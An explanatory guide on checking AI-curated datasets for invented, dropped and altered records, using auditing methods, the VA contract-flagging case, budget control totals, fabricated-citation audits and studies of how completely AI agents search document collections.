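# Checking AI-Curated Data for Invented and Missing Records

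## Invented and missing records, and how each is found

Data curation means turning scattered material into an orderly collection, such as a catalogue of contracts, a table of experiments taken from scientific papers, or a register of people compiled from old files. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do much of this work. A model reads the documents and writes a table or structured file, sometimes with thousands of entries. People then search the result, count its entries and base decisions on it, often without going back to the documents.

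A table that a model builds from documents can contain entries that nothing in the documents supports, and it can lack entries that it should have. Rereading every document and building the table by hand would find all of these errors, but it would make using the model pointless. Other checks take less work, and the basic ones come from financial auditing, where people have long faced the same two errors in company accounts.

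### Four kinds of error

Suppose a town council gives a model a folder of contracts and wants one record for each. A *record* is one entry in the output. It has fields, such as supplier, date and price, and each field holds a value. A *source item* is what a record should represent in the original material, in this case a contract.

- An *invented record* is a record that no source item supports. The table lists a street-lighting contract with a firm called Harlow Electric, and the folder holds no such contract.
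- A *dropped record* is a source item that should have a record and has none. The folder holds a contract for cleaning the schools, and the table has no row for it.
- An *altered value* is a field in a genuine record whose value differs from the source. The contract gives a price of £48,000 and the table gives £84,000.
- A *false merge* combines two source items into one record. The council signed two contracts with the same road builder, and the table has a single row with the date of one and the price of the other.

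All four are errors relative to the source. If the council lost a contract before anyone scanned it, the table can match the folder and still be missing some of the council's spending. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) lists gaps in the source and lack of access to documents as causes of incompleteness, separate from imperfect extraction. Comparing the output with the source can catch only imperfect extraction.

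### Vouching and tracing

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets auditing rules for companies listed in the United States. Its standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, separates two claims that a company makes in its accounts. "Existence or occurrence" means that the assets in the accounts exist and that the recorded transactions happened. This claim is false if the company records sales it never made. "Completeness" means that the accounts include every transaction that belongs in them, which is false if the company leaves out its debts.

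Auditors test these claims by working through records in opposite directions. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Implementation Guides* (2019) describe *vouching* as following recorded information backward to an earlier record or a physical thing, and *tracing* as following information forward from a document to a later record. To vouch a sale, the auditor picks a line in the ledger and looks for its invoice. To trace a sale, the auditor picks a delivery note and looks for its line in the ledger.

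In AI-curated data, the output corresponds to the ledger. An *output-to-source check* finds invented records by starting with a record in the output and looking for its support in the source. A *source-to-output check* finds missing records by starting with an item in the source and looking for its record in the output.

Neither check can replace the other, because a checker can only find fault with an item they have picked. Drawing rows from the table will never turn up the school-cleaning contract, which has no row, and drawing contracts from the folder will never turn up Harlow Electric, which has no contract. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on audit sampling, likewise says that an auditor who samples recorded items cannot detect omitted ones, and must sample from a source that includes them, such as shipping documents to find unrecorded sales. A bigger sample doesn't help. The standard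 counts a badly chosen procedure as "nonsampling risk", which remains even when the auditor examines every item.

A checker can find invented rows by tracing every contract to its row and ticking that row off, which leaves the invented rows unticked. Doing this by hand is almost as much work as redoing the original work.

Checking in either direction can expose an altered value, since the record and the item both exist, but only if the checker compares the fields after finding a match. False merges are harder to catch. The road builder's row matches a real contract, and each of the two contracts leads to a row that looks about right, so the checker has to notice that both lead to the same row.

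### Precision, recall and a table with the right number of rows

Two standard measures quantify these errors. *Precision* is the share of output records that are correct, and *recall* is the share of source items that the output captured correctly. *F1* combines them into one figure, their harmonic mean.

precision = correct records ÷ all records in the output

recall = correct records ÷ all source items

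F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is closer to the lower of the two than their ordinary average is. If precision is 100% and recall is 50%, the ordinary average is 75% and F1 is about 67%.

Suppose a source has 10,000 items and a model returns 10,000 rows. The model has invented 150 of the rows and dropped 150 of the items, and every other row is right. That leaves 9,850 correct records. Precision and recall are both 9,850 ÷ 10,000, or 98.5%, so F1 is also 98.5%.

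The row count matches the item count exactly, but it would also match if 3,000 records were invented and 3,000 items were dropped. Leaving aside merges and duplicates, the row count minus the item count equals the number of invented records minus the number of dropped items, so a matching count shows only that the two errors are equally common.

A formula for recall can easily include this mistake. Razniewski and colleagues define the recall of a knowledge base, a large store of facts such as Wikidata, as the number of facts it holds on a subject divided by the number an ideal knowledge base would hold. This works because they assume, for simplicity, that every stored fact is true. That assumption fails for the 10,000-row table, yet their formula gives it a recall of 100%. The numerator should count only correct records, and identifying those requires checking the records.

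Altered values lower both precision and recall. If 100 of the 9,850 genuine rows also had a wrong price, and the user counted those rows as incorrect, both measures would fall to 97.5%.

Precision and recall are equal in the worked example, but they can differ. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Scientific Information Extraction*, Schneider, Maitra and colleagues (2026) asked three models for details of a machine-learning paper, including its inputs, its dataset size and the accuracy of its models. They scored the replies against an answer key they had made by reading the paper. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored a perfect 1.00 for correctness and 0.80 for completeness. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.87 for correctness and the same 0.80 for completeness. One paper is far too little evidence to rank the models, but a user who checked only what Claude reported would have found no errors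 and missed the omissions that lowered its completeness score.

### Identifiers, and why free text is hard

Omission is easiest to find when every source item has a stable identifier, meaning a label that stays with the item and belongs to no other. A contract number will do, or a line number that someone adds before the model sees the file. Call the set of identifiers in the source S and the set in the output T. Then:

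S − T = identifiers in the source but not in the output (dropped records)

T − S = identifiers in the output but not in the source (invented records)

Mathematicians call this operation a set difference, and a spreadsheet can do it for 10,000 rows almost instantly. If the items in the worked example had identifiers, S − T would list all 150 dropped items without anyone opening a document. This makes it practical to check every item, which was too laborious by hand. The set difference also reveals a false merge when the merged row keeps only one of the two identifiers.

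*Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) includes a small test of this kind, with names as the identifiers. The experimenters gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 lists of US presidents to sort, then counted the missing and extra names in each reply. In 42 of 200 trials the model left out at least one name, and in 64 it added presidents who were not on the list. Neither error occurred with lists of up to ten names. Omissions started at 15 names, in 3 of 20 trials, and affected more than half the trials at 25 and 30 names. Additions were the main error on the longest lists, affecting 85% of trials at 40 names. Every added name belonged to a real president, so checking only whether each name was real would not have caught any of the additions.

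Set difference compares only identifiers, so it misses a row with the right contract number and the wrong price. It also ignores repetition. An invented row may reuse a real row's number, so the user has to look for duplicate identifiers separately. The identifiers must come from outside the model. If the model numbers its own records from 1 to 10,000, the sequence will have no gaps even if the model dropped some of the source records.

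Free text rarely has identifiers, and often it isn't divided into distinct items. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a record before anyone can say that one is missing from a set of interviews. Razniewski and colleagues contrast the member countries of the United Nations, which form a definite list, with a person's hobbies. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether a list of his hobbies should also include going for walks or eating chocolate. More reading won't settle that. A rule might, such as admitting only hobbies pursued in a registered association, but it would narrow what the table covers.

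*Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) illustrates how much depends on such rules. Barali and Paudel assembled 558 documents, including emails, receipts and job advertisements, in which earlier researchers had marked the items of interest. They wrote counting rules, an AI assistant applied the rules to the marked lists, and one of the two researchers checked each of its decisions by hand. The resulting lists had the same number of items as the original marking in only 423 documents (76%). Each researcher then counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the lists. One matched the listed number in 35 documents and the other in 38. These mismatches occurred even though the texts were short and the people counting had written the rules. Any recall figure for free text depends on a counting rule, so a user should ask what the rule was.

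Omissions also affect what a user can conclude from an empty search. Database researchers distinguish the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything absent from the data is false, from the *open-world assumption*, under which it is unknown. If a council officer searches for school cleaning, finds nothing and concludes that the council has no such contract, they are making the closed-world assumption, and confirming that every row in the table is correct would not justify it.

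### How a model comes to omit or invent

Sometimes the model never receives the whole source. In *Stan*, Furst and Venkateshwaran (2026) used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to analyse transcripts of 35 thermodynamics lectures. Each transcript ran to about 13,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), but their software's default limit was 2,048, so the model received only about the first 15% of each lecture. This caused both missing and invented records, since the model could not record anything from the remaining 85%, and some files included exam problems that appeared nowhere in the lecture. The files were well formed, their contents were plausible, and there was no warning. The only outward sign was that an analysis took about 2 seconds, compared with about 60 for the full transcript. Raising the limit fixed the problem.

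Long outputs can also fail. *ExtractBench* (2026) tests models on documents that require very long structured answers; its research papers need about 310 list entries each on average, mostly because of their citation lists. Of the failures to produce a usable file, 41 (40%) were empty responses, and nine more broke off when the model ran out of room. A list that stops early but closes properly is much harder for a user to notice than a file that won't open.

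*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that a model listing things in one pass would omit some even with no length limit, because without a skeleton to follow it has no criterion for telling when the list is complete. That seems right, but it can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4.1 left out names in the presidents test even though the prompt contained the complete list.

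Which error is more common seems to depend on the task. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), which tested models on lists of patients' current medicines, precision was at least as high as recall in all 20 combinations of model and input format, so the models generally missed medicines more often than they invented them. One of those models, Llama 3.1 8B, listed far too many questions on the lecture transcripts, including filler such as "right?" and "okay?". When Furst and Venkateshwaran asked it to find, classify and filter questions in one step, it returned exactly eight questions, with invented timestamps, for each of 26 of the 35 lectures. The pattern disappeared when they split the task into finding questions and then filtering them.

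The output format can also lead a model to invent an answer. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked thirteen models questions that the supplied material could not answer, such as how people had reacted to a social media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies. In ordinary prose, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 2% of trials. When it had to complete a form that required the mood of the replies and had no "insufficient evidence" option, it made one up in all 40 trials. Ten of the thirteen models did so every time. Adding the option reduced GPT-5.5's rate to zero, but the nine open-weight models (those that anyone can download) still fabricated an answer in 60 to 100% of trials. In a table, this error would put an unsupported value in a genuine record.

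Barali and Paudel found a similar effect on whole entries. They asked eight open-weight models for lists, and in some runs the required format set a minimum number of entries higher than the number of true items in the document. The minimum raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4%, and to 90.1% when the software enforced it. When asked for at least three requests from an email that contained only one, Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, another sentence from the email, and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

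Every word of that is in the source, but the sign-off is still an invented record because no request supports it. About half of the surplus entries passed a check that looked only for the text in the document. An output-to-source check must also establish whether the source contains an item of the right kind, which takes more judgement than a text search. When Barali and Paudel added a line telling the models to list what was there if the document held fewer items, the over-long lists fell back to slightly below their original level, but the share of true items left out rose to 24.3%, from 17.0% with no minimum. Anyone who changes a prompt to stop inventions should then check for omissions.

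### A budget of human checks

"Without redoing the work" is best understood as a limit on the number of checks. In each check, a person takes one record and looks for its counterpart in the source, or takes one source item and looks for its counterpart in the data. If a check takes three minutes, 10,000 checks take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, while 400 checks take 20 hours.

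Auditors openly economize in this way. The PCAOB sampling standard allows it when the cost and time of examining all the data, weighed against the harm a wrong conclusion from a sample could do, justify accepting some uncertainty. Otherwise, the auditor has to examine all the data. The PCAOB standard on evidence gives three ways to choose what to test: everything, specific items that look important or suspicious, or a sample. Testing everything makes sense where a machine can do it, as with set difference, which takes almost no human time. Picking out suspicious rows is a sensible way to find errors, but the auditor can't project the result onto the rest of the table. To estimate an error rate, the user needs a random sample, whose size depends on how much certainty they want.

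The user also has to divide the checks between table rows and source items. In the 10,000-row example, 400 randomly chosen rows would contain about six invented records on average and no dropped ones, so the user could conclude that the table was 98.5% right without learning that 150 items were missing. With 200 checks on rows and 200 on source items, the user could expect to find about three errors of each kind.

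Splitting effort evenly between the two checks isn't always best, partly because one can take more work than the other. When a row carries its provenance, a recorded link to its place in the source, the checker can go straight to the right page to see whether the record was invented. To find records missing from free text, the checker first has to read a passage and list everything in it that deserves a record. This is slow and will be tempting to skip, but a pharmacist worried about a missing medicine should put most of the effort there.

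## Contracts, budgets and reference lists: lookups, repeated values and totals

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a program to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. DOGE was a cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran. The VA runs hospitals and other services for veterans. Its press secretary said it had 76,000 contracts, while Lavingia said it had 90,000. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and Lavingia finished a first version of the program on his second day in the job.

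The program used an OpenAI model in two passes. On the first, the model filled in fields for each contract, such as the contract number and "total contract value". On the second, it labeled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", Lavingia's word for those the department could do without. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, obtained the code and the flagged contracts, and reported in June 2025 that the model had listed more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each. Some of them were worth as little as $35,000.

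On both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. A log of the text sent to the model would have shown this limit. In a companion article on the prompts, ProPublica put the number of $34 million contracts at around 1,100. It said values were wrong because the program sometimes supplied an outdated version of a contract and the model sometimes copied an irrelevant number from the page. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it.

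These are altered values, so matching records to contracts would not have exposed them.

### Counting repeated values

A frequency table lists each distinct value in a column and the number of records that share it, starting with the most common. A spreadsheet can produce one in seconds. In the VA data, $34,000,000 would have been at or near the top, with a count of about 1,100. The contracts that the program flagged covered work as different as maintaining a gene sequencer, analysing blood samples and providing internet service, so there is no good reason for a thousand of them to have the same price.

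Some repeated values are genuine, such as a standard fee or a single spending limit shared by several suppliers under a framework agreement. The frequency table can't distinguish these from errors, but opening a few contracts can. Even if half of the $34 million values had been right, checking five contracts at random would have turned up at least one wrong value about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Five contracts would have been too few to estimate how many values were wrong.

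The same count is useful for every column, including dates, names and blanks. In one VA record, the model entered "not found" in every field and still labeled the contract munchable. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. Counting records per document can also help. It would have made it obvious that Llama 3.1 8B returned exactly eight questions for lecture after lecture.

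A frequency table only exposes errors that many records share. If the model had misread each contract differently, each wrong price might have appeared only once. Sorting the column and checking both ends finds some of these errors, but it will miss a £48,000 price recorded as £84,000, because that value falls in the middle.

### Joining the output to a register

A *register* is a list of real things, such as companies, patents or published papers, that somebody keeps independently of the output. USASpending, for example, is a public database of US federal contracts. Experts told ProPublica that it already held accurate contract information, so the model did not need to extract the values.

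To check the output against a register, the user performs a *join*, which pairs rows from two tables that have the same identifier. Here the identifier is the contract number. For each pair, the user then divides one value by the other:

ratio = value in the output ÷ value in the register

The ratio of output value to register value is 1 for a correct record and about 971 for a contract with a register value of $35,000 and an output value of $34 million. Sorting by this ratio would have put the worst errors at the top, whether or not the same wrong value occurred elsewhere. The unpaired rows are the set differences again. Those found only in the output may be inventions, and those found only in the register may be omissions.

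Lavingia's program had the model extract the contract number as well as the price, and a wrong number matches either nothing or somebody else's contract. Taking the number from the department's own filing system would be safer. The user also has to decide which amount to compare, because the money committed so far can be much less than the maximum a contract allows. Registers have gaps, and a reviewer who treats one as complete will reject genuine records.

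Congressional staff carried out a check of this kind on a different VA list. In May 2025 the department told Congress that it had terminated more than 445 contracts. Lawmakers found at least 80 that had ended under the previous administration, along with badly wrong values, as the House Veterans’ Affairs Committee Democrats reported in *Takano, Blumenthal, King, Colleagues Demand Full Accounting of Cancelled VA Contracts*. Some of the listed contracts did not appear as cancelled in the Federal Procurement Data System, then the government's official record. (The government replaced that system with SAM.gov in February 2026, according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology.)

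Checking each contract in the register against the department's list would test the list for omissions. In a June 2025 letter from the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, two senators wrote that staff had extracted from federal databases more than 650 VA contracts terminated between January 20 and May 30. The department's list has roughly 200 fewer, but it dates from May 16, so the difference does not measure how many contracts it left out. Matching contract numbers over the same dates would give that count.

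ProPublica's reporters also used public contracting websites, as they explained in GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*. They looked up flagged contracts one at a time to find out whether the department had really cancelled them. They couldn't learn from the websites what the contracts did, so they then tried to talk to people who knew.

### Whether people had already caught the errors

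Lavingia accepted that his program made mistakes. He told ProPublica that VA staff later corrected the wrong values and that he would never recommend running his code and acting on its output. He also said that no contract ended "without human review". Pete Kasperowicz, the VA's press secretary, said decisions to cancel or shrink a contract came after multiple reviews by employees, including contracting experts and senior staff. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, but that does not show that a wrong price influenced any of the decisions.

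The replies are plausible, but they don't show how careful the reviews were. Staff told ProPublica that, before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract. One internal email limited the justification to 255 characters.

In September 2026 the VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published a review of the cancellations. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a blog summary, officials received 1,049 contract actions on February 21, 2025 and had less than 11 hours to review them. One person working without a break would have had under 38 seconds for each, although several offices shared the work. The inspector general still found that the department generally complied with the rules for terminating contracts, Heckman reported in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of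 reviews* (2026).

The department's staff can miss an absurd price. The inspector general found that in May 2025 the department told Congress a single contract action was worth more than $21 billion, 284 times the true figure of about $74 million. A faulty VA dashboard produced that number, not Lavingia's program, so it does not contradict his statement that staff corrected his errors.

The erroneous entry was more than eleven times the combined value of the 585 cancellations the department had announced in March, which was $1.8 billion. Oliverio (2026) reports in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* that the department first valued everything it had cancelled at $120.9 billion, while the inspector general arrived at $1.1 billion. Adding up the column and comparing the total with a known figure would have exposed the error without anyone opening a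 contract.

### Control totals in a state budget

A *control total* is a sum from outside the extraction that the extracted values have to match. Budgets contain many of them, because they list a total for every group of lines, and then totals of those totals.

In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used these printed totals to check an extraction that had no answer key. Their source was the 2020–21 finances of Karnataka, a state in southern India, in seven PDF volumes totalling 1,054 pages. Indian budgets arrange spending under nested headings, with Major Heads near the top, Minor Heads and Detailed Heads below them, and Object Heads, the individual lines, at the bottom.

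The researchers converted each page to an image because the PDFs often stored the regional-language text in garbled form. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the data from the pages in order. It also received the previous page's data with each page, so it could follow tables across page breaks. A separate cleaning step moved misplaced values back into their columns.

A numerical check then added up the Object Heads and compared the sum with the printed total for their Detailed Head. A second check tested whether the extracted figures agreed for Minor Head totals that the budget prints in two different tables. Overall, 1,952 of 2,311 checks passed (84%). Adding up the results by volume gives 1,304 matches out of 1,634 for the sums (80%) and 648 out of 677 for the repeated totals (96%).

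The Karnataka figures that Gemini extracted could be much more accurate than the 84% pass rate suggests, because a sum involves many numbers and one wrong digit is enough to make it fail. In an example the researchers give from page 3 of the first volume, a heading has amounts in four columns, for different years and budget stages. Two columns matched and two did not, so the whole heading counted as a failure. Suppose a typical heading has nine lines and a total, each with four amounts, for 40 numbers altogether. If each number had a 99.4% chance of being right, independently of the others, all 40 would be right only about 79% of the time. The figures could also contain errors that no check caught.

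The program prints the page and heading for each failure, so a person would have 359 places to look instead of 1,054 pages to retype.

The table below shows how the check responds to four mistakes. The amounts are made up, and the first column of figures shows the amounts printed in the budget.

| Line | Printed | Digits reversed | Line dropped | Amounts exchanged | Block dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
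| Salaries | 420 | 420 | 420 | 185 | – |
| Materials | 185 | 158 | 185 | 420 | – |
| Equipment hire | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | – |
| Travel | 60 | 60 | – | 60 | – |
| Total for road repairs | 760 | 760 | 760 | 760 | – |
| Sum of extracted lines | 760 | 733 | 700 | 760 | – |
| Result | pass | 27 short | 60 short | pass | no check |

The size of the gap between a stated total and the sum of the extracted lines can be a clue to its cause. Reversing two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9, so a shortfall of 27 may come from reversed digits. If the shortfall is 60, a line of exactly 60 may be missing, and a checker can look for it in the source. A gap of one or two may only mean that the budget rounded its figures.

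If the model swaps the amounts for salaries and materials, both lines are wrong, but the check still passes because the total is unchanged. This is a realistic mistake in a table where values can slip into the wrong row. The check also misses other errors that don't affect the total, such as "Travel" becoming "Training" or an invented line with an amount of zero.

If the model drops the whole block, including its total, there is nothing left to compare within the block, but a check one level up can still find the omission. Suppose a transport budget has a printed total of 1,200, made up of road repairs (760) and street lighting (440). Without road repairs, the only remaining subtotal is 440, which is 760 short of the printed total. This only works if the model kept the transport total and the user runs the check at that level.

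Dropped blocks can improve the pass rate. If 90 of 100 checks pass and the model then drops the ten blocks that failed, the rate becomes 90 out of 90. The user should count the totals printed in the source and confirm that the same number of checks ran. The model should also copy each total from the page, because if it calculates a missing total from its own lines, the check will pass whatever the lines contain.

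Aggarwal and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing headings as well as amounts. They built a tree of headings from each of two tables that should have the same structure, and tested whether the trees were identical. The share of identical pairs ranged from 74% in the second volume to 97% in the fifth, even though 87% of numerical checks passed in the second and only 81% in the fifth. Evidently a volume can have sound arithmetic and faulty headings, or the reverse.

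### Looking up references

A reference list has no totals to check, but its entries can be looked up in registers. PubMed indexes biomedical papers, Crossref records the digital object identifiers (DOIs) that publishers assign to papers, and OpenAlex and Google Scholar cover research more widely. Looking up references is a good way to find invented ones. When someone asks a language model for sources, it may supply a plausible title, authors and journal for a paper that does not exist.

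In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers for fabricated references. They checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, 77% of the 125.6 million in those papers.

Their matching rule worked in stages. Software retrieved the PubMed or Crossref record for each identifier, compared its text with the reference as printed, and flagged mismatches. Other software then removed garbled entries. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, set aside references that were merely careless, such as one with a loosely shortened title. Finally, the researchers searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They called a reference fabricated only if its title was in none of the four, and otherwise counted it as a real paper with the wrong identifier.

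An audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The audit cannot show that a language model wrote any particular reference, since fraudulent paper-writing businesses also make them up.

Three reviewers independently examined 500 entries to measure false alarms and put the system's precision at 91%. If that holds for the whole list, about 360 of the 4,046 references are not fabricated. The test did not measure recall, so the number of fabricated references the system missed is unknown. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, said the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods.

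All those stages were necessary because fabricated references were so rare, at about one in 24,000 of those checked. A simpler lookup that wrongly flagged one in a thousand genuine references would have produced about 97,000 false alarms, or 24 for every fabricated reference.

The 23% of references without a PubMed identifier are a bigger worry. Most were websites, books and similar sources, but an invented paper has no identifier of its own either, so inventions may be more common in this group than among the references that Topaz and colleagues checked.

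### Estimating inventions from an earlier error rate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, accepted that a lookup will always fail for some genuine references and tried to subtract these from the unmatched total. They searched by title for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections, and the first search matched 95.1%. A language model then removed items that were not academic papers, and software re-extracted misread titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. A Google Scholar search reduced it further.

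What remained still included real works that no database held. But such works were also there before chatbots, and the unmatched rate had been fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers treated that earlier rate as the normal level of false alarms and counted only the excess:

estimated inventions = unmatched references now − unmatched references expected at the earlier rate

If 1% of references used to go unmatched and 1.4% of 100,000 do now, the estimate is 1,400 − 1,000 = 400 invented references. It doesn't show which 400 were invented. For 2025, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 invented references across the four collections.

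They estimated 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in the same archive over more than three years. The requirement for a PubMed identifier probably explains much of the difference. I would treat the *Lancet* figure as a minimum. The larger estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else raised the unmatched rate after 2022.

A user can apply this method to other kinds of data by running the same lookup on a batch of records that people compiled by hand. If 3% of those have no match in the register, then a 3% unmatched rate in the model's output does not by itself suggest that the model invented records.

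### When the lookup itself is wrong

The clearest warning about false alarms comes from an audit that its author withdrew. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. A reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's breakdown, and İlter published a correction in November. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14%.

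Most of the original "phantoms" came from the way the program extracted text from PDFs. When the space after a DOI had disappeared, the program joined the DOI to the next word and then reported that the identifier did not exist. It also treated scraps of tables and captions as references. Of the 939 phantoms, none was a fabrication, and the new lookup automatically confirmed that 652 were references to real works. The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 real fabrications.

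For the second attempt, İlter took the reference lists from the files the authors had typed them in. The new matching rule used *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, converted to a percentage similarity. A title at least 85% similar to a registered one counted as a match, and one between 50% and 85% as a partial match. Every substantive word in the cited title also needed a close counterpart in the registered one.

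That last condition guards against titles that differ in only one important word. Comparing words would not help with titles that differ only in a number. "Street lighting contract 2024" and "Street lighting contract 2025" are different contracts, but their titles differ by one character in 29, which makes them about 97% similar. Numbers and dates should therefore have to match exactly.

İlter also separated "not found" from "not checked", so that a real paper would not look invented because a database failed to respond. The automatic stage was still poor at picking out fabrications. Of the 49 references it reported as not found or as having an identifier that belonged to another work, only five were fabricated. The other eight fabrications were among the partial matches, because their titles resembled those of real papers. İlter found them by reviewing 326 doubtful references with help from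 an AI assistant, but no second person confirmed the verdicts.

Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls *chimeric references*, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. Two of these had the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so a program that tested only whether the identifier worked would have approved both. A check also has to confirm that the title, authors and identifier all belong to the same register entry.

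Ready-made tools have the same difficulties. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five of them on 104 references from three documents. Their manual check had found 71 sound references and 33 with problems, from wrong authors to works nobody could trace.

| Tool | Problem references found (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
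| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Three documents are too few to rank the tools, but every tool flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. At that rate, a list of 10,000 references with 14 fabrications, close to the rate İlter found, would produce well over 2,000 false alarms. A person has to check the flagged references and should expect most of them to be sound. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, confirmed only 30 of 464 candidates as hallucinated after manual checking.

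Counting repeated values can narrow the search. İlter noticed the same two invented co-authors on different references. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article claimed to have found more than 300 suspicious papers by searching for references that listed both of the common placeholder names "Doe J" and "Smith J" as authors.

Registers used to detect invented records can also come to include them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that matched no real publication and existed only because other papers had cited them. Their rule accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented reference could pass as genuine if enough authors copied it. An entry that links to the paper itself is better evidence than one based only on citations.

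A lookup can show that a paper exists, but not that the source article cited it. A real paper that the article never cited is still an invented record, like the real presidents that GPT-4.1 added to its lists. Finding such a record requires checking the list against the article.

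## Agents searching large document collections: how much was read

Often there is no register to compare the output with. A lawyer may want every exclusivity clause in thousands of contracts, or a doctor may want every case report in which a drug damaged a patient's kidneys. People increasingly give such searches to an *agent*, a language model that can open files, run commands and write programs. The agent selects what to read and when to stop, and its list of results looks much the same whether it read the whole collection or a hundredth of it. The user therefore needs to know the *coverage*, the share of the source material that the model read.

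*MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested how completely agents search. It used ten collections in which every document already had a label, so the researchers knew which documents an agent should return. The smallest collection has 4,676 clinical texts, some containing a medical error, and the largest has 290,956 pairs of a statement and a passage, some of which contradict each other. Others involve contract clauses, court opinions and computer programs. The documents an agent should return made up roughly 4 to 8% of each collection.

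GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6 Astra worked in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents, and Claude Opus 5.5 worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. The researchers drew ten random halves of each collection, which gave 100 runs per agent. As a simple baseline, they had a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, read every document in one half of each collection.

| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Cost of ten searches, one per collection |
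|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 62.8% | 64.9% | 56.4% | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.6% | 65.0% | 61.0% | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 60.9% | 64.4% | $317 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | 80.8% | 43.5% | 54.5% | $29 |

(The F1 column averages the scores of separate searches, so it is lower than the F1 of the average precision and recall.)

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. GPT-6.1-Sol found 95.5% of the clinical texts with errors but only 20.3% of the contradictions. The clinical collection was small enough to fit more or less whole into the model's working memory.

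### Judging a document and finding it

The agents could usually recognise a target document when they saw one. When Zhang and colleagues gave them only 100 documents per task, half of them targets, the agents' F1 scores were between 92.9% and 94.0%.

Part of the drop from there to the full search comes from the rarity of targets, which makes false alarms a larger share of what is flagged, as in the reference lookups. An agent that recognises 93% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of other documents would have a precision of about 95% among 50 targets and 50 others, but only 44% among 400 targets and 9,600 others.

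Recall is different because it depends only on the targets. An agent that recognises 93% of targets but returns only 63% must be failing to examine many of them properly. The size of the collection also matters. The two Codex agents had an average recall of 80.0% and 84.3% on a tenth of each collection, but on the full collections GPT-6.1-Sol fell to 48.4% and GPT-6 Astra to 53.1%. Opus 5.5 fell only from 84.2% to 81.2%, because it searched differently.

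### Searching with rules

The Codex agents mostly read a small sample, wrote a program to pick out likely targets, checked some of its matches and revised it. In one run on all 290,956 statements and passages, GPT-6.1-Sol first printed 295 pairs, then wrote rules to find contradictions in negations, numbers, dates and actions. It returned 3,260 pairs, of which 2,057 were correct, a precision of 63%. The collection has 11,638 contradictions, so the run's recall was 18%.

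Rules miss errors that their writer did not anticipate. GPT-6 Astra screened factual claims partly by looking for words that were absent from the evidence. One false claim swapped two reviewers' ratings, and the rule missed it because both numbers were in the evidence. In another task, GPT-6.1-Sol had to find programs that an online judge for programming contests had rejected. It ran the programs on the sample inputs printed with each problem, but 221 of the 305 rejected programs pass every sample and fail only on the judge's hidden tests. It missed 197 of those 221.

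One faulty rule can remove a whole class of targets, so these omissions are not random. A user can ask to see the rules and try to think of a target those rules would miss. This takes minutes and needs no programming if the agent explains the rules in words.

### Reading in batches

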